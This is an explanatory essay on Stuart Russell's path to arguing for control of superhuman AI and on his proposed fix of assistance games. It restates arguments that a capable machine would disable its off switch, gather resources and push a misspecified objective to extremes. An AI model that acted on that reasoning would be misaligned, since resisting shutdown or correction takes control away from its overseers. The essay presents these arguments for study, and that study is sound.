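# Stuart Russell and the case for controlling superhuman AI: how a leading AI researcher came to make it, and whether his field listened

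## Who is Stuart Russell, and how did AI researchers regard long-term risk before 2013?

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2013 he has also been one of the most prominent AI researchers to argue that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Others had made versions of that argument for decades, but most AI researchers had paid them little attention. Part of what Russell added was his standing among those researchers.

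### Career and standing

Russell wrote game-playing programs as a schoolboy in London but regarded them as a hobby, he told Quanta Magazine in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), and he went to Oxford to study physics. One conversation helped put him off the subject. Russell recalled in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that a particle theorist at Oxford was translating the 81 "grand unified theories" then in existence into mathematical logic. The theorist told him he had got through 64 and found only three that really differed. Two of those had no observable consequences, and testing the third would take about 10^31 years. Russell took a first-class degree in 1982 and a Stanford doctorate in computer science in 1986, according to *Stuart Russell*, a biography from the University of California institute CITRIS, and then joined the Berkeley faculty.

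Russell first became known outside his own corner of machine learning for his work on what it means for a machine to be rational. In economics, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A gamble with an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4. In any realistic situation, this sum is infeasible to compute. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) gives the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. The machine could also calculate the best use of its thinking time, but that calculation takes time too and is often harder than the original problem.

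Russell and Subramanian's solution was to look for the best program instead of the best action. A real machine has finite speed and memory, so only a finite number of programs can run on it. At least one of those programs does as well as any other in a given kind of environment, and they called such a program "bounded optimal". They showed how to construct bounded optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting plant as an example. Russell also worked on "rational metareasoning", in which a program decides whether each further bit of thinking is worth the time. A chess player who reasons this way doesn't spend time working out how to win after a stupid reply that the opponent probably won't make.

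Probability was the other half of his research. The Stanford group that he joined in 1982 built expert systems, programs that chained together hand-written rules, and its members thought probability largely irrelevant. Two graduate students, Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman, introduced the group to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which represent how likely causes are to produce effects and use probability theory to infer causes from effects. Russell explains the advantage with meningitis. It causes a stiff neck about equally often everywhere, but the chance that a patient with a stiff neck has meningitis depends on whether there is an epidemic, or whether the patient has just been in a car crash. Rules that inferred disease from symptoms were therefore fragile, and by 1988 Russell had concluded that his teachers were wrong about probability. He went on to work on combining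 probability with formal logic, which is named as a fundamental contribution in the citation for a later prize, in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2022 award winners* (2022).

Russell had authority in the field, but none of this work was in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that has driven most progress in AI since about 2011. In 2017 he was still asking deep-learning enthusiasts why teaching a network to recognise sheep should count as a step towards general intelligence.

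The textbook probably did more for Russell's reputation than any single result. It came out in late 1994, based partly on some 200 pages of lecture notes, when the expert-system industry had collapsed and Russell feared that the whole field would fail. Earlier textbooks treated search, game playing and language as separate subjects. Russell and Norvig presented them all as one problem, an agent choosing actions that serve its objectives, under different assumptions about the world. Classical search, for example, applies when the agent can see everything, nothing happens by chance and no one else is acting. In a 2023 TIME profile of Russell, Henshall reported that 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries used the book, by its own count. That figure is too recent to measure his reach in 2012, but the book was already in its third edition by that year.

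Russell's peers honoured him early in his career. He and Sarit Kraus won the 1995 Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives to outstanding young scientists (IJCAI, 1999). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, elected him a fellow in 1997, as did the Association for Computing Machinery in 2003 and the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2011.

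### Objectives, superintelligence and control

An objective is the quantity that a machine is built to maximize. Economists call it a utility function, and researchers who train machines by trial and error call it a reward. For a chess machine, it might be the number of games won. The designers choose the objective, and the machine looks for actions that increase it, including ones the designers never thought of. In 1960, after a checkers program had learned to beat its author, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who put a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the purpose they want. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made the point with a machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If it were intelligent enough, it would turn the whole planet into a computer for the job.

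Superintelligence means a machine that makes better decisions than people across nearly all tasks that matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it a little more strictly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, meets neither definition because it could only play chess.

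The control problem is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, explained in a ten-minute talk in March 2008 why pulling the plug, most people's first answer, might not work. Omohundro (2009) published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk*. Suppose a robot's objective is to win chess games. It can't win any more games once it is switched off, so any plan that ends that way scores very badly against its objective. If the robot can foresee being switched off and can act to prevent it, it will, even without a survival instinct or any hatred of people. More computing power also helps win chess games, so by the same reasoning the robot will acquire resources, regardless of who gets hurt.

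The argument holds only if the objective covers future games as well as the current one, the machine has some model of itself and of the people around it, and it can act beyond the board. No chess program of 2008 came close to meeting these conditions, so it is easy to see why a working researcher would have dismissed the argument as science fiction.

### The people who worried

Worry about long-term risk is as old as the field of AI. Alan Turing expected that machines would at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design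 a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The first step follows from the definition, but the explosion doesn't, because each round of improvement might be harder to find than the last. Most early writing left such gaps open. Burden et al. (2023) call most of the thinking on human-level AI before 2000 "extremely speculative", and note that Turing himself admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. Russell complains instead that his colleagues read Good, agree that it sounds right, "and then they just go back to work".

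By the 2000s the people still thinking about long-term risk were mostly outside mainstream AI. Bostrom, at Oxford, argued that a superintelligence given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would convert first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also argued that it would keep this goal, because a machine with goal X has a reason not to switch to goal Y if it sees that switching would make X less likely. On this view the choice of the first goal is nearly irreversible, which makes it enormously important. Even so, he thought that superintelligence would help against other dangers, such as weapons built with nanotechnology, and that the safest course was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

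Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in San Francisco that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He, Salamon and colleagues summarised the institute's case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), which is more careful than the institute's reputation would suggest. They argued that a machine indifferent to people might use the energy and materials people need to live for something else, and they dismissed robot rebellion as fiction. They conceded that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive and that diminishing returns might slow an intelligence explosion. They still expected a fast one, because they thought computing power would be plentiful by the time anyone wrote the right software. Their remedy was "Friendly AI", a machine whose benevolent goals stay stable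 while it rewrites itself. Since human values are too complicated to write down, they suggested that the machine might learn them by watching people and asking questions, which is close to what Russell later proposed.

These writers and mainstream AI researchers knew of each other. Yudkowsky and colleagues cited Russell and Norvig's textbook as evidence that AI was advancing, and the textbook's third edition described Yudkowsky's proposal. Omohundro was an outsider only in a loose sense, since he had been a computer science professor. But he gave his talk outside the field's main conferences, at a new one on artificial general intelligence, a small group's name for the old aim of human-level AI.

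### What the field thought

Russell had tried to interest his colleagues in the question once before. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most people in the field didn't care to discuss the long-term effects of major advances in AI. This account comes from *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes on an interview with him by the charity evaluator GiveWell. It is limited evidence of the field's views, because it records one man's impression some fifteen years later, when he was already campaigning on the issue.

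In the same interview Russell listed reasons why researchers had said little about long-term risk. Science fiction and a fringe "usually lacking strong technical credentials" had dominated the topic for years. Researchers saw talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their field. They also had more immediate problems to solve, and no technical framework existed for studying this one rigorously. Only the lack of a framework has much to do with the merits of the question. It is also the most respectable reason, since scientists tend to leave alone problems they don't yet know how to study.

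An AAAI panel provides better evidence than Russell's memory of how AI researchers regarded long-term risk. Horvitz, who as a student had helped bring probability to Stanford, was at Microsoft Research and president of AAAI when he convened the panel in 2008 to study AI's long-term future, with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. AAAI says its remit expressly included concerns about the "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The 25 members were leading researchers, including Kraus, who had shared the 1995 award with Russell, and Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later disagreed with Russell in public. Russell was not a member. Most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering, and several members presented the results at IJCAI that July.

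Russell told GiveWell that the panel's primary conclusion was that such technology was too far off to be of present concern. The chairs' own account, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), makes a stronger claim. It reports "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, and says the group that had studied these questions wanted to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Russell's version could stop holding if progress sped up, whereas a claim that the danger is unlikely ought to come with some reason why Good's or Omohundro's argument fails. The report gives none, though it mentions a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". It also traces the worry chiefly to lay people, futurists and novelists, and doesn't answer the argument about objectives that Omohundro had presented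 a year earlier.

To the panel's credit, its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, which Russell's line also leaves out. Some of them wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and to find out how likely one was. Little seems to have come of this quickly. The chairs had described their report as interim, and a book reprinted it three years later still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). The study did lead Horvitz to set up a hundred-year programme of reports on AI at Stanford. In his founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), he treated loss of control as an open question that deserved study, though he expected delays in putting useful AI to work to remain the bigger problem.

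Russell was roughly right, though, about the lack of urgency. The chairs contrasted their situation with that of biologists in 1975, who had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, and noted that AI scientists openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Selman's recollection is also close to Russell's. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a later talk, he wrote that the general sentiment had been for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". He added that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist.

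## When and why did he change his mind?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, Russell dates his change of mind to 2013, four years after the AAAI panel met. He writes that by then he was convinced that the risk from superhuman AI belonged in mainstream research and was "possibly the most important question facing humanity". He published this recollection when he was already running a research centre on the subject, and people tend to tidy up the story of how they came to their views. Documents from the time mostly support his account, but they change one of the dates and make the shift in his views look more gradual.

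### The question in the textbook

The question came from a novel by David Lodge. Russell's parents had sold Lodge their house in Birmingham, and Russell, who had just moved to Berkeley, decided to read some of his books. In *Small World*, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. This dismays the critics, who had been more interested in the fight than in the truth. Russell thought one could ask the leaders of AI a similar question: what if you succeed? They were trying to build machines at least as intelligent as people, and hardly anyone was considering what would happen next.

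He and Norvig closed the first edition of their textbook, dated 1995, with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?". By Russell's description, it raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. He later told Quanta Magazine that he wrote it because people in AI weren't thinking much about success, probably because it was too far away.

The third edition, published in 2009, went much further. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant passages at length. The first chapter mentions Yudkowsky's Friendly AI as a concern and cites both him and Omohundro. Chapter 26 lists six risks from AI. Five, including lost jobs and lost accountability, get a paragraph or two each, while the sixth gets three and a half pages under the heading "The Success of AI might mean the end of the human race".

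Russell and Norvig gave three reasons why an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software. It might misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system, for example, could mistakenly detect an attack and launch a counterattack that kills billions. Its designers might give it the wrong utility function. A machine built to minimise human suffering could conclude that, because people will always find some way to suffer, it should kill them all. Or the machine's learning might lead it to behave in ways nobody intended.

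Russell and Norvig called this last danger the most serious and gave it the most space. They thought a machine could be dangerous whether or not its values could change. A powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its day, and no way to revise them, would now be fighting to bring back slavery. A machine that could revise its morals might notice that people think it acceptable to kill insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and then reason the same way about people. They also retold Omohundro's argument about the chess program and a version of Minsky's story in which the machine is working on the Riemann hypothesis. They concluded that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

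So Russell's textbook contained the core of his later argument, that a capable machine with the wrong objective is dangerous, four years before he says he was convinced. That doesn't prove he already believed it, because the book has two authors and a textbook is supposed to report what other people think. It may also have misreported Yudkowsky. Russell and Norvig described the challenge as one of "mechanism design", with a system of checks and balances. One LessWrong reader objected that these terms belong to the theory of managing many agents with different interests, whereas Yudkowsky had located the problem elsewhere. The reader suspected that Russell and Norvig had either misunderstood him or were quietly disagreeing. Another reader reasonably asked why a textbook author with these concerns didn't work on the problem himself or speak up more loudly.

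### Beijing and Dulwich

Russell spent much of the next few years in Paris, where he held a visiting professorship, the Chaire Blaise Pascal, from 2012 to 2014, according to a University of Cambridge biography. On 10 January 2013 he gave a lecture to LIG, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble. The announcement, *Unifying logic and probability* (2013), shows that he spoke about his old research subject. This is only weak evidence that risk wasn't yet on his mind, since experts invited to speak at a laboratory usually talk about the field they are known for.

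Seven months later he put the question to the field. On 9 August 2013 he chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?" in Beijing at IJCAI, the field's main international conference. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, announced the event because its fellow Anders Sandberg was on the panel. The other members were Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI; Joanna Bryson, who had helped write a set of British principles for robotics; and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car.

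Russell's slides from *The Future of AI* are the best evidence of what he thought at the time. He starts with why researchers work on AI, giving the field's usual assumption that more intelligence is better. He then lists reasons to expect success: progress was accelerating, an industrial and military race was under way, and the field might soon have a roadmap. After quoting Good, he says that success would be the biggest event in human history, and adds on the next slide "and perhaps the last event in human history".

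The slides end with questions, such as what the best and worst cases might be and whether the solutions are technical or social. The main source for his recommendations is Bryson's blog post *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013), which she wrote later that month because she was already starting to forget the details. She thought that Russell, when someone in the audience asked what the panellists were proposing, said AI researchers should get their act together, as biological weapons researchers had under President Nixon, and should do better than the physicists. This was much stronger than the open question of 1995. Bryson had wondered who would come on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, but the hall was full.

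In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a talk in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London, as a chance to try out his ideas "in public for the first time". That can't be quite right, because the line he quotes from the talk was on the Beijing slides, shown to his colleagues three months earlier. Perhaps by "public" he meant people outside the field. He had to find funding and four panellists for Beijing, so he must have been taking the question seriously by the first half of 2013.

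The Dulwich audience was mostly retired people without scientific training, so Russell kept the talk completely nontechnical. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

1. Everyone dies, for example in a pandemic or an asteroid impact.
2. Everyone lives forever, because medicine has solved ageing.
3. People invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe.
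4. A superior alien civilisation visits.
5. People invent superintelligent AI.

He picked the fifth because a superintelligent machine could help people avoid catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. He thought its arrival would be much like the fourth event, the arrival of superior aliens, but far more likely. He asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had announced they would land in thirty to fifty years. He said there would be pandemonium, whereas the response to superintelligent AI had been underwhelming.

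This is a good argument that success would matter enormously, but a weak one that success is likely or would be dangerous. The comparison is frightening mostly because the aliens have purposes of their own and have announced when they will arrive. Nobody had announced a date for superintelligence, and most of the AAAI panel would have said that it was a long way off. Russell himself mentioned that people have some say over what AI is like, which makes it less alarming than aliens. To get from "biggest event" to "perhaps the last" he needed the argument about objectives, which doesn't appear in his account of the talk.

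### On the Paris Metro

Russell had the idea he now treats as the start of his solution during his time in Paris. He was on the Metro to a rehearsal with his choir, listening to the piece they would be practising, Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. The music made him think about what is valuable in human experience. He decided that if AI had a purpose, it was to improve the overall quality of that experience. But an AI system has no built-in definition of that quality, so its designers can't simply make it the objective. The system would have to keep learning what people want.

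The accounts disagree about when this happened. Maggie Jackson, who interviewed him in 2022 for *AI and Uncertainty*, an article in Skeptic magazine, places the scene on a winter evening in 2014. The website TeamDay, summarizing a much later podcast interview, dates an "epiphany" in Paris to 2013. De Quetteville gives the earliest date in *Will AI rule the world?*, a newspaper interview that puts the journey "nearly 10 years ago". He was writing after *Human Compatible* came out in 2019 and while General Sir Nick Carter was still head of the British armed forces, a post Carter left in November 2021. That points to 2012 or earlier. Russell's chair ran from 2012 to 2014, which is compatible with any of the three years. All three accounts rest on what he said long afterwards.

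Whether the journey came before or after Russell began speaking publicly about the problem matters more than the exact year. If it took place in 2012, he had the beginnings of a solution before he spoke, and having something to work on may have helped persuade him that the problem was worth raising. If it took place in early 2014, he had already been lecturing on the problem for months and was looking for an answer. He told de Quetteville that the idea came in a flash, "So I tucked it away". This fits the earlier date better, because it would be odd to tuck away a possible answer to what you already consider the most important question facing humanity.

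Russell probably needed more than one train journey to develop the full idea, whatever the date. He told Jackson that a key part of the epiphany was realising that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent. But in spring 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that "we will have to build in these value functions", and that he was still working on where a machine could get an approximation of human values. The two statements are compatible, since a machine could start with some built-in values and remain unsure about the rest. Still, his memory of the epiphany may include some of his later theory.

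### Going public

By the end of February 2014, Russell was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge concerned with threats that could lead to human extinction. GiveWell's notes of its conversation with him on 28 February list the position, and an interview in *Science*, *Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), gives 2014 as the year he joined. If both are right, he joined in January or February. The physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark were also on the board by May (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014).

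The film *Transcendence* then gave them an occasion. Johnny Depp plays a Berkeley AI professor. Anti-AI activists shoot him, but before he dies, his mind is uploaded to a supercomputer, where it soon surpasses human abilities and threatens to take over the world. In April 2014, National Public Radio called Russell, who was at a conference in Iceland, to request an interview about the film. He hadn't seen it, because it wouldn't open in Paris until June. He was stopping in Boston on the way home for a Defense Department meeting, so he took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing it. He sat in the second row and shrank in his seat when the activists shot the professor.

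On 19 April 2014 the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, by Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Russell calls it a review, but it uses the film mainly to introduce the subject. The four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". They described self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri as mere symptoms of an "IT arms race" backed by unprecedented investment.

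Much of the rest came from Russell's talks, including the line about the biggest event in human history and the aliens, who now send a text message and get the reply "OK, call us when you get here". The article also cited weapons that choose their own targets as a nearer danger, which is presumably why the campaign group Stop Killer Robots has a page about the article.

Russell and his co-authors also complained in the article that little serious research on these questions was going on outside small non-profit institutes, and they named four: the Cambridge centre, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Russell had now signed an article that treated Yudkowsky's institute as one of the few places doing serious work. Many AI researchers would have counted that institute as part of the fringe that Russell had blamed,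 when talking to GiveWell seven weeks earlier, for putting them off the topic.

He was the only AI researcher among the four authors, but when the Independent printed its version on 1 May, the headline named only Hawking. The blogger Eugene Wei passed the article on under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell thought this association with science fiction had kept his colleagues away from the subject. After the article appeared, he writes, he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

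### Why 2013?

The reason Russell gives most often is the speed of progress in AI. In 2009 the chairs of the AAAI panel had written that AI scientists found their own progress somewhat disappointing. From about 2011, deep learning brought dramatic advances in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation, which Russell counts among the field's most important open problems. He wrote in his Beijing slides that progress was accelerating, so this isn't just an explanation he came up with later. In 2015 he was impressed by a program that had learned to play Atari games in a matter of hours from only the screen and the score. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he said. That result, like some of his other later examples, came too late to have changed his mind in the first half of 2013.

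Faster progress better explains why Russell found the question urgent than why he found AI dangerous. As late as 2019, he thought superhuman AI still needed several breakthroughs and was quite unlikely to arrive within a few years. But progress had weakened the excuse that success was too far away to think about.

He also pointed to money and competition. The slides mention an industrial and military race, and the April 2014 article mentions an arms race. Neither explains why a race makes things worse. Presumably, competition brings the technology sooner and makes it harder for any one company or country to slow down over a risk that may never materialise.

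It is hardest to assess whether better arguments changed his mind. In 2015 Russell told Quanta Magazine that over the previous few years the community had gradually refined its arguments for why there might be a problem. The most convincing, he said, was that people might build a system that is extremely good at maximising a utility function that isn't quite right. He illustrated this with the paperclip example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but that book came out in the summer of 2014, after Russell had gone public, and Bostrom had been using the example since 2003. In December 2014 Russell credited Omohundro and others with the more substantial arguments, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), but he had already cited Omohundro in his own textbook in 2009.

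So Russell knew at least the outline of the best arguments four years before he acted on them, and they can't have been enough on their own to change his mind. But he did change how he ranked them. In 2009 the wrong utility function was one of three dangers, and he and Norvig thought unintended learning was more serious, but by 2015 he put the wrong utility function first. Most likely, rapid progress in AI made him return to an argument he already knew, and he found it stronger the second time. This is an inference, but it fits the dates better than any one of his reasons does alone.

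It is much less clear who might have influenced him in person. In *Human Compatible*, he describes becoming convinced but doesn't name anyone who persuaded him. Sandberg could have brought him Bostrom's ideas, but Russell put the Beijing panel together, so he was already interested. The earliest evidence of his link with Hawking and Tegmark is from 2014. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, would have had good reason to claim some of the credit. Yet in its October 2013 post, *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, MIRI says only that it is happy about the "mainstream academic exposure" and mentions the Beijing panel as something readers may like to know about. Henshall reports that Human Rights Watch emailed Russell in 2013, but the email was about autonomous weapons, a different problem.

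All this suggests that Russell mostly persuaded himself, by reading and by watching his field speed up. Private conversations may also have influenced him, but these are rarely recorded.

### Was it a conversion?

Russell does not appear to be a convert, since there is no sign that he ever thought superhuman AI would be safe. He raised the question in 1995, tried to interest his colleagues in it with a workshop a few years later, and in 2009 co-wrote three and a half pages on how AI might end the human race. He told de Quetteville that finding his own field might endanger his species had been no great shock, because he had read a lot of science fiction as a child.

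In 2013 Russell came to see the question as more important, and over the next year or so he began to reorganise his working life around it. "Conversion" is a reasonable word for the change in his work, but it is misleading about his beliefs, because he had been open to the arguments for eighteen years. This affects how much his example should count with other researchers. If he had been a firm sceptic, his change of mind would have been good evidence that the arguments were strong. As it is, it is better evidence of how fast AI had begun to advance.

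## What is his argument, and what does he propose instead?

Russell gave a short version of his argument in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a 2014 comment for the website Edge. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day. Russell told this story to answer the suggestion that superhuman AI must be centuries away. It shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, though most things they dismiss don't happen so soon. Russell thought it was enough to argue convincingly that there was a "more-than-infinitesimal" possibility of AI ending in disaster, and didn't claim to have proved that it would.

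Russell's argument has two premises. The first is that the objective people give a machine may not match what they value, because human values are very hard to define. The second is that any sufficiently capable machine will try to keep running and to gather resources, since both help it carry out its task. If both premises are true, a capable machine can pursue the wrong objective and resist correction.

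### What the objective leaves out

Russell supports the first premise with a fact about optimisation. Suppose a machine's objective includes only some of the variables that determine the outcome. The machine will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so does not lower its score on the objective. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

Suppose a machine divides 100 units of land between a factory, which gets x units, and woodland, which gets y. People want some of each, and the value they get is the square root of xy, but the machine maximises x alone. An even split would give people a value of 50. But the trees stand on land the factory could use, so the machine clears them all. That leaves y at 0, and people get a value of 0.

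The harm depends on how far the machine goes. Going from 50 to 60 units of factory lowers people's value by only about one point, while going to 90 lowers it by 20. If the land had started with 20 units of factory and 80 of woodland, the machine would have raised people's value from 40 to 50 before destroying it. Anyone who tested the machine only during that rise would have approved of its objective.

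The example also depends on how people's values combine. If people cared only about the sum of x and y, a factory would be as good to them as a wood and they would lose nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when the loss is certain. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, more of each is better, and all compete for limited resources. The machine's objective leaves out at least one attribute. Roughly, a machine that keeps optimising will eventually push people's utility below any given level if gains in some attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in others and the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

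Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so they put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same eventually happens with any other pair.

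The proof assumes that the machine optimises for ever and that nobody steps in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can end up better off if they revise the objective at regular intervals. Other researchers have proposed limiting how hard a machine optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several such proposals. In the land example, such a limit would mean stopping at 60 units. But people can revise a machine's objective or stop the machine only as long as it doesn't prevent them.

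### Why the machine would resist

The second premise is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, which Russell sums up by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose a robot's only objective is to bring coffee. It expects to succeed 99% of the time if it disables its off switch and 98% of the time if it doesn't. The gain is only one percentage point, but the objective gives the robot no reason to forgo it. People's power to stop the robot, like the woodland, is a variable that the objective leaves out.

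This is why Russell dismisses the reply that people can always switch a machine off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book, he compares that reply to saying that people can beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. The comparison works only if the machine is already better than people at the contest over switching it off, as AlphaGo was at Go.

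Russell also doesn't expect a more intelligent machine to correct its own objective. He points out that you can give a self-driving car any address as its destination, and making it a better driver won't make it refuse addresses divisible by 17.

None of this requires malice or consciousness. Russell blames what he calls the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Control theory, statistics and economics work similarly. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the standard model "a mistake" that comes from applying to machines a definition of intelligence meant for people. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their own objectives, but a machine has only the objectives its designers managed to write down. That is fine in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. Outside such games, "being better at making decisions is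 not the same as making better decisions", as Russell wrote in another piece for Edge.

Russell's claims also grew stronger. In 2014 he argued for a possibility that was more than infinitesimal. By 2022 he wrote that the standard model makes it "almost inevitable" that machines with the wrong objectives will take control. For that to happen, designers have to leave something important out of the objective, the machine has to pursue it to an extreme, and people have to fail to change it in time. This is plausible if the machine outperforms people at everything, but Russell supports it mostly with stories about genies and King Midas. His main real example is social-media algorithms that get more clicks by changing what their users want. These algorithms illustrate an objective that leaves out something important, but the companies that run them can still switch them off.

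### Three principles

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes replacing the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

He wrote the principles to guide the people who design machines, not as rules to be coded in directly. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. "Behaviour" includes choices, requests, commands and doing nothing. The machine should give at least a small probability to every logically possible preference, so that it can account for whatever evidence it finds.

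Under the first principle, the machine has no interests of its own, so it has a reason to keep running only if that helps people. The second gives it a reason to be careful. If the machine in the land example were unsure whether people liked woodland, it would have a reason to ask before clearing any.

But uncertainty changes what the machine does only if it can expect to learn more, so the proposal also needs the third principle. Suppose the machine thinks a wood is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, and it has no way of finding out. It should then treat the wood as worth 5, so it again has a fixed objective. Russell makes this point himself in *If We Succeed*.

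In his piece for Edge, Russell imagined machines that hold a long conversation with people, and read much of their literature and history, before doing anything serious. He thought they would have plenty of evidence to learn from, because most of what people have written or filmed is about what people do and what others think of it. He admitted that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and didn't expect the problem to be easy in practice.

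### The assistance game

Before the book came out, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mathematically defined what Russell now calls an assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote the paper with three co-authors, including Dragan and Russell.

They started from inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what someone wants from how they behave, which Russell had been writing about since 1998. It has two flaws as a way of aligning a robot with a person. First, a robot that watches its owner make coffee might end up seeking coffee for itself. Making the owner's reward the robot's objective easily fixes this. Second, the technique assumes people behave as if the robot weren't there. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach someone else to do it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare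 coffee is.

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, s, and each chooses an action. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where a is the human's action, b is the robot's, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ, and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Both players try to maximise the expected sum of the rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming in the teaching or the learning.

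Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human likes paperclips very slightly better. If she considered only her own work, she would make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of θ and assumed she was following her preference would conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1. It would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but a robot that recognizes the signal will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by acting slightly against her own taste to show the robot what she wants.

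Written objectives still have a place in this scheme. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats them as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot should interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If someone writes "maximise factory space" while thinking about car parks, the objective doesn't show what they want done with woodland, so a robot that comes across a wood should be careful with it.

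Under certain assumptions about a robot's initial beliefs, one can prove that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value for the human. This is the kind of result Russell means by "provably beneficial AI". But the proof is about a mathematical model, and much of the difficulty lies in satisfying its assumptions. The robot has to interpret human behaviour correctly, and people often act against their own preferences. For example, a robot that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that a chess player who lost by mistake had wanted to lose.

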